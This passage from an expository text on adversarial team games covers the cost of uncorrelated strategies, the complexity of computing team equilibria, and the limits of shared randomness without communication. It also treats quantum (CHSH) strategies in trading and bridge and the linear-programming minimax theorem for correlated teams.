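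The ratio changes if a constant is added to every payoff, and the bound assumes payoffs between 0 and 1. In the game with two teammates and one opponent, the values 1/2 and 1/4 give a ratio of 2. Adding 1 to every payoff does not change optimal play, but it lowers the ratio to $1.5/1.25=1.2$.

Most games are also far from the worst case. Basilico and colleagues generated 100 random games for each combination of $n$ and $m$, with payoffs between 0 and 1, and divided the correlated value by the value of the best independent strategies their solver could find. Since the solver did not always find the optimum, these ratios may be higher than the true ones but not lower. For three players the average ratio settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew, and it stayed close to 1 even for five players. Among the more structured games they tried, the exception was the Bertrand oligopoly, a model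 of price competition between firms, in which correlation seemed to matter more as players had more actions. Random games probably understate the loss for teams whose members have to match each other's actions, because random payoffs seldom depend entirely on matching.

### Computing a team-maxmin equilibrium

Independent strategies are also harder to optimize than correlated ones. The team's payoff multiplies its members' probabilities together, so the maximization is no longer a linear program. Basilico and colleagues illustrate one consequence with a game that they corrected from a 2008 paper by Hansen and colleagues. Two teammates receive 1 if they both choose their first action and the adversary does too, 2 if all three choose their second action, and 0 otherwise. If each teammate plays the first action with probability $p$, the best choice makes the adversary's two replies equally good:

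$$p^2=2(1-p)^2,\qquad p=2-\sqrt2\approx 0.586 .$$

The team's value is $6-4\sqrt2\approx0.343$. All the payoffs are whole numbers, but the value and the probabilities are irrational. A linear program with rational coefficients has a rational optimal value, so no such program can have this value as its optimum. A correlated strategy would let the team secure an expected payoff of 2/3, by putting probability 2/3 on the first pair of actions.

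Finding a TME is hard even if an approximate answer is enough. For a fixed number of players, the problem is FNP-hard: a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every search problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Few researchers expect such an algorithm to exist. Basilico and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Borgs and colleagues that rules out approximating the team's value to within $3/m^2$ in polynomial time, under the usual assumptions. The result holds even with two teammates and payoffs of 0 and 1.

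The permitted error in this result shrinks as the number of actions grows. For a fixed error $\varepsilon$, Hansen and colleagues gave an algorithm whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. It tries every combination of simple strategies, in which each teammate draws uniformly from a list of about $\ln m/(2\varepsilon^2)$ actions, possibly with repeats. There are too many lists for this to be practical. With two teammates, ten actions each and an error of 0.1, the algorithm needs more than $2^{87}$ iterations.

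General-purpose optimization software did better in experiments by Basilico and colleagues. Given an hour per game, it usually found optimal solutions to three-player games with up to 15 actions per player. For games with up to 130 actions per player, it found strategies that secured on average at least 70 percent of a proven upper limit.

A method that takes less computation improves one teammate at a time. If the rest of the team keep their strategies, the remaining teammate and the adversary are playing an ordinary two-player game, which a linear program solves. Repeating this for different teammates never lowers the team's guarantee. In random games the method came close to the best known solutions, but it can stop too early. In the three-penny game, if both teammates start by always showing tails, the method stops immediately because neither can raise the guarantee above 0 alone, even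 though they could guarantee 1/4 by each flipping a fair coin. The section on why the problem is hard covers the complexity of TME in games with several moves.

### Settling for any Nash equilibrium

A team could instead look for any Nash equilibrium, not just the best one, but it may do badly. The same three-penny game has a Nash equilibrium in which the teammates show tails, the opponent shows heads and the team receives nothing. Basilico and colleagues conclude that the ratio between a team's payoffs in its best and worst Nash equilibria can be infinite, even with two teammates and two actions each.

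Finding some equilibrium is nevertheless easier than finding a TME. A TME is a global maximum, over the team's independent strategies, of the payoff that the team can guarantee against one adversary, and finding it may require searching the whole strategy space. But step 3 of the existence proof above used only the fact that no small shift in the team's strategies raises its guarantee. This also holds at a local maximum, so a local maximum is enough to give an equilibrium.

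*Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) turns this observation into an algorithm. The team takes small uphill steps on the landscape until it reaches a nearly level point. A linear program then finds a strategy for the adversary that completes an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own strategy. The running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in $1/\varepsilon$.

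Each extra decimal digit of accuracy multiplies $1/\varepsilon$ by ten, however, so high accuracy still requires a lot of computation. A fast algorithm in the usual sense would take time polynomial in the number of digits. Theorists explain why such an algorithm is unlikely by using classes of search problems that always have a solution, grouped by why a solution must exist. PPAD contains problems where a fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution, such as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. PLS contains problems where a solution must exist because a series of local improvements has to end. CLS (continuous local search) contains the problems that belong to both. The complete problems in a class are its hardest, and no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the complete problems of any of these three classes.

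The 2023 paper shows that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium for a team against one adversary is CLS-complete, but its evidence of hardness came from games with many teammates. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) proves that two teammates are enough. The proof starts from a problem already known to be CLS-complete, finding an equilibrium where both players use the same strategy in a two-player game with identical payoffs. It then adds an adversary whose payoffs force the two players to behave alike. The paper also describes a game with two teammates and one adversary whose only Nash equilibrium has irrational probabilities, so accepting any equilibrium does not always avoid them.

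Several adversaries are no harder to handle than one if they don't affect each other. *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, 2026) considers rangers who patrol a reserve against several poachers. Each poacher's payoff depends only on the rangers' choices and his own. The poachers would therefore gain nothing from sharing random numbers, and the analysis can treat them as one adversary. This combined adversary has exponentially many joint actions, but the algorithm doesn't need to list them because it computes each poacher's reply separately. It finds an approximate equilibrium in a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the game and proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$.

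Finding an equilibrium can remain hard even when payoffs have a simpler structure. In a polymatrix game, each pair of players plays its own two-player game, and a player's payoff is the sum of his or her payoffs from these games. If every pair plays a zero-sum game, computing a Nash equilibrium takes polynomial time. In the team version, opponents play zero-sum games with each other, while teammates play games that give them both the same payoff. Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries*, prove that finding a Nash equilibrium in the two-team version is at least as hard as any problem in CLS, even if each player has only two actions and the members of one team play no games among themselves. In that restricted case the problem is CLS-complete, and gradient descent finds an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium in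 time that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. In 2025, Anagnostides and colleagues extended the hardness result to polymatrix games with two teammates and a single adversary.

The polymatrix problem is PPAD-complete with three teams, but Anagnostides and colleagues (2025) describe the case of two full teams as wide open. They do prove PPAD-completeness for a stricter task, in which two teams of three play a symmetric game and the goal is to find an equilibrium where both teams use the same strategies. This holds even if the required accuracy is only moderate. Learning methods that have both teams follow the same rule from the same starting point can only arrive at equilibria of this kind, so they cannot always reach one in polynomial time unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. Hollender and colleagues report a 2026 result on general min-max problems, where one side minimizes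 a function that the other maximizes. Finding a point at which neither side can improve by a small step is PPAD-complete, even when neither side's choices restrict the other's. Two-team games are a special case of these problems, so this result alone does not show that they are equally hard.

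## Why no strategy without communication does better

A team can randomize in many ways besides drawing a joint plan before play. Its members might toss coins during the game, share some dice rolls with only part of the team, or bluff more often with some cards than with others. None of these methods guarantees the team more than its best correlated strategy does, as long as the members send no messages during play and use ordinary random numbers.

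### The argument

Let $r$ stand for all the random numbers that the members might use, whether shared or private.

1. Suppose that $r$ takes a particular value. Nothing random then remains in the members' behaviour. Each member's action depends only on the information set that he or she has reached, so together the members follow a joint plan, $\pi^r$.
2. Before the game, nobody knows $r$. The team therefore plays each joint plan $\pi$ with probability $\mu(\pi)=\Pr(\pi^r=\pi)$, and these probabilities make up a correlated team strategy.
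3. Against any joint plan $\rho$ of the opponents, the team's expected payoff is the same as if it had drawn its plan from $\mu$ directly. Its guarantee is therefore no higher than that of the best correlated team strategy:

$$v_{\text{cor}}=\max_\mu\,\min_\rho\,\sum_\pi \mu(\pi)\,u(\pi,\rho).$$

The argument covers players whose action probabilities depend on what they see. Suppose a poker player wants to bet 30 percent of the time with a jack and 80 percent of the time with a queen. Before the deal, the player can draw a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then bet with a jack if the number is below 0.3 and with a queen if it is below 0.8. Once drawn, the number determines what the player will do with either card.

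It also covers random numbers that only some members share. In the dice game of Brice and colleagues, where each pair of teammates shares a die, the three dice together determine all three calls. The calls are all heads or all tails, each with probability 0.278. The remaining 0.444 is on plans in which one player says heads and the other two say tails, which never win. A random draw shared by all three players can move this probability to the unanimous plans, raising the team's chance of winning to 1/2.

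Farina, Celli and colleagues (2021) describe sampling from a joint distribution before the game as the best a team can do in *Connecting Optimal Ex-Ante Collusion in Teams to Extensive-Form Correlation*. In *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gardiner, Romero and colleagues (2026) agree that shared randomness gives players who cannot communicate the broadest class of strategies, provided they have no quantum equipment.

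### What the random numbers must not reveal

The argument depends on the random numbers carrying no information about the game. *Team Decision Problems with Classical and Quantum Signals* (Brandenburger and La Mura, 2011) shows that a team can do better when they do carry information. In the paper's simplest example, a team has to guess whether chance moved left or right, and it can be right only half the time. If the team has a coin that always lands heads after a left move and tails after a right move, it can guess correctly every time, because seeing the coin amounts to observing the chance move.

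A coin can also carry a hidden message between teammates. In another of their examples, Ann and Bob are on the same team:

- With probability 1/3, chance gives Ann the first move. She can stop the game for a payoff of 1 or pass the move to Bob, who then earns the team 2 by choosing left and 0 by choosing right.
- With probability 2/3, the game goes straight to Bob, who earns 0 by choosing left and 2 by choosing right.

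Bob cannot tell whether Ann has moved. The best joint plan is for Ann to stop and Bob to choose right, which is worth $\tfrac13\cdot1+\tfrac23\cdot2=\tfrac53$. If each of them tosses a coin on their turn, and Bob's coin lands heads exactly when Ann has already tossed hers, then Bob always knows what to do and the team gets 2. Brandenburger and La Mura exclude such coins by requiring that the odds for one member's coin do not depend on which other coins the team has tossed.

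The argument also requires each member to reach any given information set at most once in a game. Otherwise a player could toss a new coin on each visit and act differently each time, which no deterministic plan allows. In an example that Brandenburger and La Mura discuss, two people share a job with two steps, and neither knows whether the other has already acted. The payoff is 4 for doing the steps in order, 1 for repeating the first step, and 0 for starting with the second. If both must follow the same instruction without randomizing, their best option is to perform the first step, for a payoff of 1. If each tosses a separate fair coin to choose a step, the average payoff rises to 5/4. With two coins that always land on opposite sides, it rises to 2.

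This difficulty disappears if the plan can give Ann and Bob different instructions. It can assign the first step to Ann and the second to Bob, and if each is equally likely to act first, the team again averages 2. The problem does not arise in two-team games as defined earlier, because each player has their own information sets and perfect recall. Under this condition, *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games* proves that correlated strategies produce exactly the mixtures of what the team could produce with independent ones.

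### Without an opponent, one joint plan is enough

If a team has no opponent, its expected payoff from a correlated strategy is an average over joint plans, and an average cannot exceed its largest term:

$$\sum_\pi\mu(\pi)\,u(\pi)\;\le\;\max_\pi u(\pi).$$

The team can simply play the best plan every time. Brandenburger and La Mura prove this for team decision trees with ordinary random signals. The same holds against opponents whose strategy is fixed and known, because they behave like a chance move. The team then needs only a joint best response, which is the joint plan that earns it the most against that strategy.

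Shared random numbers become useful when an opponent can choose a reply. For any correlated strategy $\mu$,

$$\min_\rho\sum_\pi\mu(\pi)\,u(\pi,\rho)\;\ge\;\sum_\pi\mu(\pi)\,\min_\rho u(\pi,\rho).$$

On the left, the opponents choose one reply without knowing which plan the team drew, while on the right they choose the most damaging reply to each plan separately. In two-against-two pennies, an even mixture of HH and TT gives 1/2 on the left and 0 on the right. Team A suffers the same drop if B learns how A's coin landed.

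### Messages during play

In a simultaneous game with no private information, teammates who share random numbers gain nothing by talking during play, because they have no cards or observations to report and could have agreed on anything else beforehand. Zhang notes that a correlated team with identical payoffs already counts as a single player in such a game. In two-against-two pennies, A's guarantee would stay at 1/2 even if its members could talk during play. Talking would help only if they had no shared coin, in which case one of them could toss a coin and tell the other the result.

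In a game tree, players learn things after planning ends. The communication device of Celli and Gatti lets a team use this information, because each recommendation can depend on everything the members have reported so far. An equilibrium in which the members report truthfully and follow the recommendations is a team-maxmin equilibrium with a communication device (TMECom). Members have no reason to lie, since they all receive the same payoff.

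If $v_{\text{com}}$ is the team's value with this device and $v_{\text{ind}}$ its value with independent strategies, then

$$v_{\text{com}}\;\ge\;v_{\text{cor}}\;\ge\;v_{\text{ind}}.$$

A communication device can do at least as well as a correlated strategy by ignoring all reports and drawing a joint plan at the start. A correlated strategy can reproduce independent strategies by drawing each member's plan separately.

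Celli and Gatti use a game with a spy to show how much messages can be worth:

1. The adversary secretly picks one of $m$ actions.
2. One member of the team, the spy, sees the choice but has no decision to make.
3. Each of the other members picks one of the same $m$ actions, without seeing any earlier choice.
4. The team receives 1 if all of these picks match the adversary's, and 0 otherwise.

With a communication device, the spy reports the adversary's action, the others copy it, and the team always receives 1. Without one, the others cannot use the spy's knowledge, so if the adversary picks uniformly at random, every joint plan matches with probability at most $1/m$. The team can guarantee $1/m$ by drawing one action uniformly for everyone to play, so $v_{\text{cor}}=1/m$. With a single guesser, independent strategies also achieve $1/m$, so shared random numbers add nothing and the whole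 difference comes from communication. With several guessers who randomize independently, the team also incurs a loss, measured by the price of uncorrelation.

The spy in this game has no way to signal. If the spy had a visible move with $m$ options, the team could agree on a code beforehand and win every time without a communication device, because the adversary would already have chosen by then. How well correlated strategies can do therefore depends on the moves the rules allow, and the argument above already accounts for signals sent through those moves.

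An agreed plan can still replace some messages. *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games* compares two small games in which the second teammate sees nothing before choosing. In one, the first teammate also sees nothing, and the second can work out the first's move from the plan they drew. In the other, the first teammate sees whether the adversary went left or right. From the plan, the second teammate knows how the first would respond to each move, but not which move the adversary made. Whatever correlated strategy the team uses, the second teammate therefore chooses each action with the same probability after left as after right.

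In the spy game the ratio $v_{\text{com}}/v_{\text{cor}}$ is $m$. With a single guesser, this equals the square root of the number of final positions in the tree, so it has no upper limit as games grow. Typical ratios seem to be much smaller. Celli and Gatti generated random three-player games with two actions at each decision and payoffs between 0 and 1. For trees with $2^{11}$ final positions, the spy game's formula gives a ratio above 45, but the average in their experiments was below 2. Random payoffs rarely make everything depend on one player's observation, so these averages may be a poor guide to games built around hidden cards.

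### Why full communication makes the problem easier

Teammates who can talk freely and privately can pool everything they know and act as one player. Celli and Gatti turn this into an algorithm for a team facing one adversary, which goes through the game tree once and redraws the team's information sets. Two positions stay in the same set only if the member to move could not originally tell them apart and the team passed through the same information sets and took the same actions on the way to both. The adversary's information sets do not change, because the adversary hears none of the messages.

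In the new tree, the team, treated as a single player, has perfect recall. Building the tree takes time at most proportional to the square of the number of decision positions. A linear program about the size of the tree then finds the equilibrium. The whole calculation takes polynomial time, even as the number of teammates grows. In the experiments, it solved games with more than 16,000 final positions within an hour.

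More communication therefore raises the team's payoff and makes the calculation easier, as Farina points out when comparing the three kinds of team. A player who remembers everything can choose probabilities separately at each information set. Teammates who cannot talk have to coordinate their actions across information sets by drawing a whole joint plan, and the number of joint plans grows exponentially (discussed in the section on why the problem is hard).

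### Entangled particles

The optimality argument also relies on the physical assumption that the values of the random numbers determine what each player would do in every situation. Entangled particles violate this assumption, because measurements on two of them can be correlated in ways that no shared random numbers can reproduce, even when the particles are far apart and no message passes between them.

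The standard demonstration is the CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. A referee sends Alice a random bit $s$ and Bob a random bit $t$ (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010, *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*). Without communicating, Alice answers with a bit $a$ and Bob with a bit $b$. They win if their answers differ when $s$ and $t$ are both 1, and match otherwise.

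A joint plan fixes Alice's answers $a_0$ and $a_1$ to her two possible questions, and Bob's answers $b_0$ and $b_1$ to his. To win every time, they would need

$$a_0=b_0,\qquad a_0=b_1,\qquad a_1=b_0,\qquad a_1\ne b_1 .$$

The first three conditions imply $a_1=b_1$, which contradicts the last, so a joint plan satisfies at most three of the four. The players satisfy three if they both always answer 0. Since the four pairs of questions are equally likely, the best joint plan wins with probability 3/4. The players have no opponent, so shared random numbers cannot improve on this.

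With entangled particles they can win about 85 percent of the time. Alice and Bob each take one particle of a suitably prepared pair. Each measures it at an angle that depends on the question and answers with the result:

| Question | Alice's angle | Bob's angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 22.5° |
| 1 | 45° | −22.5° |

According to quantum mechanics, their answers match with probability $\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the difference between the two angles. For the three pairs of questions that call for matching answers, the difference is 22.5°. When both questions are 1, it is 67.5°, and the answers differ with probability $\sin^2 67.5°$, which equals $\cos^2 22.5°$. The players therefore win with the same probability whatever the questions are:

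$$\cos^2 22.5°=\frac{2+\sqrt2}{4}\approx 0.854 .$$

No quantum strategy does better.

If each particle carried a fixed answer for each of its two possible angles, those four answers would form a joint plan, and the players could win at most 3/4 of the time. They win more often than that, so the particles cannot carry such fixed answers. The 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics recognized the experiments that confirmed these correlations.

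The particles don't transmit anything. Alice's answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability whichever question Bob receives, so neither can learn the other's question. Physicists call strategies with this property no-signalling, and quantum mechanics does not allow all of them. An imaginary device called the Popescu–Rohrlich box would win the CHSH game every time without sending a message, as *Test to separate quantum theory from non-signaling theories* (2017) explains. Proving the 3/4 limit therefore requires assuming that random numbers behave classically, in addition to banning messages.

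Gardiner and colleagues rank five classes of team strategy, each strictly larger than the one before: independent strategies, shared randomness, entanglement, no-signalling and full communication. A larger class helps the team only in some games, as the values below show.

| What the team may use | Two-against-two pennies (team A) | CHSH game | Spy game with one guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent strategies | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/m |
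| Shared random numbers | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/m |
| Entangled particles | 1/2 | 0.854 | 1/m |
| Any no-signalling strategy | 1/2 | 1 | 1/m |
| Private messages | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Entanglement cannot help in the pennies game, where the players have no private information and a shared coin can already produce any joint distribution. It cannot help in the spy game either, because the guesser's choice would have to depend on what the spy saw, which would be communication.

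Entanglement still gives an advantage in the CHSH game when the players must win many copies at once. Without entanglement, they can do better than by playing each copy separately, but Ambainis (2026), in *Optimal bounds on the classical value of the repeated CHSH game*, proves that they win all $n$ copies with probability at most about $0.809^n$, a rate that an earlier construction approaches. With entanglement, the probability is about $0.854^n$. For 20 copies, that is at most 1.4 percent without entanglement and about 4.2 percent with it.

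### Quantum strategies for traders and bridge players

Several researchers have looked for practical team problems with the structure of the CHSH game. In *Coordinating Decisions via Quantum Telepathy*, Ding and Jiang (2024) consider a trading firm with one server at the New York Stock Exchange and another at NASDAQ. The exchanges' data centres are about 56 kilometres apart, so a signal needs at least 188 microseconds to travel between them, while trading decisions can take as little as one microsecond. The servers should normally make opposite decisions to reduce the firm's risk, but the same decision if both detect a certain warning sign. This is the CHSH game with the winning answers reversed. If each server detects the sign independently with probability $p$, entanglement helps only when $p$ is between about 0.29 and 0.71. Ding and Jiang call the example a toy model and had no real market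 data to test it on.

In another example from Brandenburger and La Mura, two traders are each randomly assigned one of three assets and must sell it in one of two markets. They gain $m$ if they sell different assets in the same market, but lose heavily if they sell the same asset there. The best ordinary strategy that avoids the loss earns $\tfrac49 m$ on average, and a pair of entangled particles raises this to $\tfrac12 m$.

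Most simple team problems offer no such gain. *The Quantum Advantage in Binary Teams and the Coordination Dilemma* (Deshpande and Kulkarni, 2023) examines 256 classes of problems in which two people each observe one bit and choose between two actions. Entanglement helps only in classes with a "coordination dilemma", where the two should match their actions in one state of the world and mismatch them in another, and neither knows for certain which state holds. Even in those classes, whether entanglement helps depends on the costs and on how much the observations reveal.

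A situation of this kind arises in bridge bidding. *The relation between the quantum games, communication complexity problems and Bell inequalities* (2007) proposed a quantum bidding convention, and *Quantum bidding in Bridge* (Muhammad, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2014) worked one out. West is considering a very high contract and needs to know either how many key cards East has (the aces and the king of trumps) or whether East has the queen of trumps. East does not know which answer West needs and has only two safe bids, enough to answer one yes-or-no question.

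Without quantum equipment, East should always answer about the key cards. Muhammad and colleagues assume that West wants to know about the key cards three quarters of the time and about the queen the rest of the time. A bridge expert estimated that West could guess correctly about the queen 55 percent of the time. West therefore gets the right answer with probability $0.75+0.25\times0.55=0.8875$.

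In the quantum version, East chooses how to measure a particle based on both facts and uses the result to encode the bid. West chooses how to measure the partner particle based on the question and uses that result to decode the bid. The decoding works whenever the two results satisfy the winning condition of the CHSH game, and West's chance of answering correctly rises to 0.8953, or about eight more correct answers in every thousand such auctions. Muhammad and colleagues built the apparatus with pairs of photons and beat the ordinary limit for a range of probabilities.

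They read the World Bridge Federation's rules as permitting the method, because East makes an ordinary bid and no extra information passes between the partners. They add that the method might lead to a change in the rules. The 2007 proposal had already described a ban as welcome, which would be the first everyday law to take quantum phenomena into account.

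## The equilibrium between two correlated teams as a linear program

A team that can't communicate during play can do no better than its best correlated strategy, so it plans by choosing probabilities for its joint plans. If the game is given as a payoff table, a linear program finds the best probabilities. The opposing team's linear program is the dual of this one, which implies that two correlated teams always have an equilibrium and that it doesn't matter which team commits first.

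### Each team as a single player

Team A's payoffs $u(\pi,\rho)$ form a table with one row for each joint plan of team A and one column for each joint plan of team B. A correlated team strategy is an ordinary mixed strategy over the rows for team A or over the columns for team B. Schulman and Vazirani call the two sides of this table "virtual players".

To keep the formulas short, write $x_\pi$ for the probability $\mu_A(\pi)$ and $y_\rho$ for $\mu_B(\rho)$. A's expected payoff is

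$$u(x,y)=\sum_\pi\sum_\rho x_\pi\,u(\pi,\rho)\,y_\rho .$$

This is a weighted sum of the numbers $x_\pi$ when $y$ is fixed, and of the numbers $y_\rho$ when $x$ is fixed, so it is bilinear. Farina uses bilinearity to derive both main results of this section, that a linear program can find the equilibrium and that the minimax theorem holds.

### The program for team A

Team A wants the distribution with the highest guarantee:

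$$\max_x\;\min_y\;\sum_\pi\sum_\rho x_\pi\,u(\pi,\rho)\,y_\rho .$$

A linear program cannot have a minimization inside its maximization, but two changes remove it.

1. **Consider only B's joint plans.** Against a particular plan $\rho$, A's expected payoff is $\sum_\pi x_\pi u(\pi,\rho)$. If B mixes several plans, A receives a weighted average of these payoffs, which is never below the smallest of them. B can bring A down to the smallest by playing the corresponding plan every time. The inner minimum is therefore the smallest payoff that any single joint plan of B leaves to A.
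2. **Turn the smallest payoff into a variable.** The smallest number in a list is the largest $v$ that does not exceed any number in the list. A can therefore maximize $v$ while requiring that its payoff against every plan of B be at least $v$.

With the conditions that make $x$ a probability distribution, the program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & v\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_\pi x_\pi\,u(\pi,\rho)\;\ge\; v &&\text{for every joint plan }\rho\text{ of B},\\
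& \sum_\pi x_\pi=1,\qquad x_\pi\ge 0 &&\text{for every joint plan }\pi\text{ of A}.
\end{aligned}$$

The payoffs $u(\pi,\rho)$ are known, and the unknowns are $v$ and the probabilities $x_\pi$. No constraint multiplies two unknowns, so the program is linear. It has one variable for each joint plan of A, plus $v$, and one inequality for each joint plan of B. Von Stengel gives the same program for two individual players, and the derivation doesn't change when a row stands for the actions of a whole team instead of one person's action. However, a team's table grows exponentially with the number of members, as the section on why the problem is hard explains.

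### Team B's program as the dual

B wants to keep A's payoff as low as possible. The same two changes, with the roles reversed, lead to

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize}\quad & w\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_\rho u(\pi,\rho)\,y_\rho\;\le\; w &&\text{for every joint plan }\pi\text{ of A},\\
& \sum_\rho y_\rho=1,\qquad y_\rho\ge 0 &&\text{for every joint plan }\rho\text{ of B}.
\end{aligned}$$

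Here $w$ is a cap on A's expected payoff, which B can enforce whatever A does.

One can also derive this program from A's, without considering what B wants. Suppose an analyst wants to prove that A cannot guarantee more than a certain amount. The analyst gives each of A's inequalities a weight $y_\rho\ge0$, with the weights adding up to 1, multiplies each inequality by its weight and adds the results:

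$$v\;\le\;\sum_\pi x_\pi\Bigl(\sum_\rho u(\pi,\rho)\,y_\rho\Bigr).$$

The expression in brackets depends only on the weights and the payoffs. If it is at most $w$ for every plan $\pi$, then the average on the right is also at most $w$, so $v\le w$. Each choice of weights therefore gives an upper bound on A's guarantee. B's program finds the weights that give the lowest such bound, and those weights are B's best correlated strategy.

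By weak duality, $v\le w$ for any $x$ and $y$ that satisfy the programs' constraints. This lets a team check how good a strategy is without knowing the best one. In two-against-two pennies, if A's shared coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and B's is fair, A's coin guarantees only 0.4, because B can reply with two tails, and B's coin caps A's payoff at 0.5. A's best possible guarantee therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.5, and neither team could gain more than 0.1 by changing its strategy.

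### The minimax theorem for teams

By strong duality, the theorem that von Neumann described to Dantzig, the two programs have the same optimal value, because each has a solution that satisfies its constraints. A can take any distribution $x$ and set $v$ to the smallest payoff it leaves A, and B can take any $y$ and set $w$ to the largest. Writing $v^*$ for the common optimal value,

$$\max_{\mu_A}\min_{\mu_B}\;u(\mu_A,\mu_B)\;=\;v^*\;=\;\min_{\mu_B}\max_{\mu_A}\;u(\mu_A,\mu_B).$$

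This is the minimax theorem for correlated teams. A can secure $v^*$ even if it announces its distribution first, and B can prevent A from getting more even if B announces first. For team A, $v^*$ equals $v_{\text{cor}}$ from the previous section.

Optimal solutions $x^*$ and $y^*$ of the two programs together form a TMECor. Because $x^*$ guarantees A at least $v^*$ and $y^*$ allows A at most $v^*$, A's payoff under $(x^*, y^*)$ is exactly $v^*$. A cannot get more against $y^*$, and B cannot push A lower against $x^*$, so neither team can gain by deviating.

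Conversely, every TMECor is a pair of optimal solutions to the two programs. In a TMECor $(x,y)$, B cannot lower A's payoff by switching, so $x$ guarantees A the equilibrium payoff, which is then at most $v^*$, the best possible guarantee. A cannot raise its payoff by switching either, so $y$ caps A at the same payoff, which must then be at least $v^*$. The equilibrium payoff therefore equals $v^*$ and both strategies are optimal, so finding a TMECor is equivalent to solving the two programs.

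### Solving two-against-two pennies

In the table for two-against-two pennies, each column gives one constraint for team A:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{B plays HH:}\quad & x_{HH}\ge v\\
\text{B plays HT:}\quad & x_{HH}+x_{HT}+x_{TH}+x_{TT}\ge v\\
\text{B plays TH:}\quad & x_{HH}+x_{HT}+x_{TH}+x_{TT}\ge v\\
\text{B plays TT:}\quad & x_{TT}\ge v
\end{aligned}$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so the two middle constraints only require $v\le1$. The other two are the ones that matter. Adding them gives

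$$2v\;\le\;x_{HH}+x_{TT}\;\le\;1,$$

and so $v\le 1/2$. To reach 1/2, A needs both $x_{HH}$ and $x_{TT}$ to be at least 1/2. Since they cannot add up to more than 1, each must be exactly 1/2, with nothing left for HT and TH. The fair shared coin is therefore A's only optimal strategy.

Team B's constraints come from the rows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A plays HH:}\quad & y_{HH}+y_{HT}+y_{TH}\le w\\
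\text{A plays HT or TH:}\quad & y_{HT}+y_{TH}\le w\\
\text{A plays TT:}\quad & y_{HT}+y_{TH}+y_{TT}\le w
\end{aligned}$$

Setting $y_{HH}=y_{TT}=1/2$ and the other probabilities to 0 makes the left-hand sides 1/2, 0 and 1/2, so B can enforce $w=1/2$. This cap equals A's guarantee, which confirms that the value of the game is 1/2. B's probabilities are also the weights used in the proof for A, with half on A's first constraint and half on its last. B has no other optimal strategy. Adding the constraints for HH and TT gives $1+y_{HT}+y_{TH}\le 2w$, so any probability on HT or TH would raise the cap above 1/2.

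Once the two teams drop the plans in which partners show different sides, the remaining two-by-two table is that of ordinary matching pennies, which also has the value 1/2. The value stays at 1/2 with any number of players on each team, because A's constraints still require the probabilities of "all heads" and "all tails" to each be at least $v$.

### Where the derivation fails for independent strategies

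Suppose now that A's two members randomize independently, showing heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$. B's best reply is still one of its joint plans, and $v$ can still stand for the smallest payoff. But A no longer chooses $x_{HH}$ and $x_{TT}$ directly, because they are now products of the members' probabilities. The two constraints that matter become

$$pq\ge v,\qquad (1-p)(1-q)\ge v ,$$

and they multiply unknowns together. In a team of $t$ members, the constraints contain products of $t$ unknowns, as in the program that Basilico and colleagues write down for the team-maxmin equilibrium. A linear program cannot express such constraints, and its duality theorem does not apply to them.

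Keeping the four probabilities $x_\pi$ as the unknowns does not avoid the problem. For two players with two actions each, a distribution is a product distribution exactly when

$$x_{HH}\,x_{TT}=x_{HT}\,x_{TH}.$$

The shared coin violates this equation because the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 0. Adding the equation to A's program would exclude the coin but make the program nonlinear.

Weak duality still holds for independent strategies, so B's even mixture of HH and TT shows that A cannot guarantee more than 1/2. A can guarantee only 1/4, but no choice of weights on the constraints gives an upper bound below 1/2. For any weights, A has a best reply that is a single joint plan. A's members can play that plan without a shared coin, so the bound is the same whether or not they have one.

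Another proof of the minimax theorem, which does not use duality, also depends on mixing. Von Stengel recommends this proof, by Loomis, as one that textbooks should include. Applied to two correlated teams, it builds up from small payoff tables to larger ones:

1. Let $v$ be A's best guarantee and $w$ B's lowest cap, attained by the distributions $x$ and $y$. As before, $v\le w$.
2. If every plan of A earns exactly $w$ against $y$, and every plan of B leaves A exactly $v$ against $x$, then $x$ against $y$ yields both $v$ and $w$, so the two are equal.
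3. Otherwise at least one plan does worse for its own team. Suppose that a plan $\pi$ of A earns less than $w$ against $y$. Delete its row. The theorem already holds for the smaller table, which has some value $\bar v$. Losing a plan cannot help A, so $\bar v\le v$.
4. Suppose $\bar v$ were less than $w$. B could then play its best strategy for the smaller table with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and $y$ the rest of the time. Every remaining plan of A would earn less than $w$. So would $\pi$, if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. B could therefore enforce a cap below $w$, which contradicts the choice of $w$.
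5. Hence $w\le\bar v\le v\le w$, and all three are equal.

(If the plan in step 3 belongs to B instead, the argument is the same with the teams exchanged.)

Step 4 requires B to mix two strategies. Correlated teammates can do this by using a shared random number to choose which one they all follow. Players who randomize independently generally cannot, because the set of product distributions is not convex.

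For teams with independent strategies, Anagnostides and colleagues define two separate values, one for each order of commitment. Farina suggests using the word "equilibrium" with care for the team-maxmin equilibrium (TME), since the minimax theorem can fail for it. Carminati and colleagues say that a TME is not an equilibrium of the game between the two teams.

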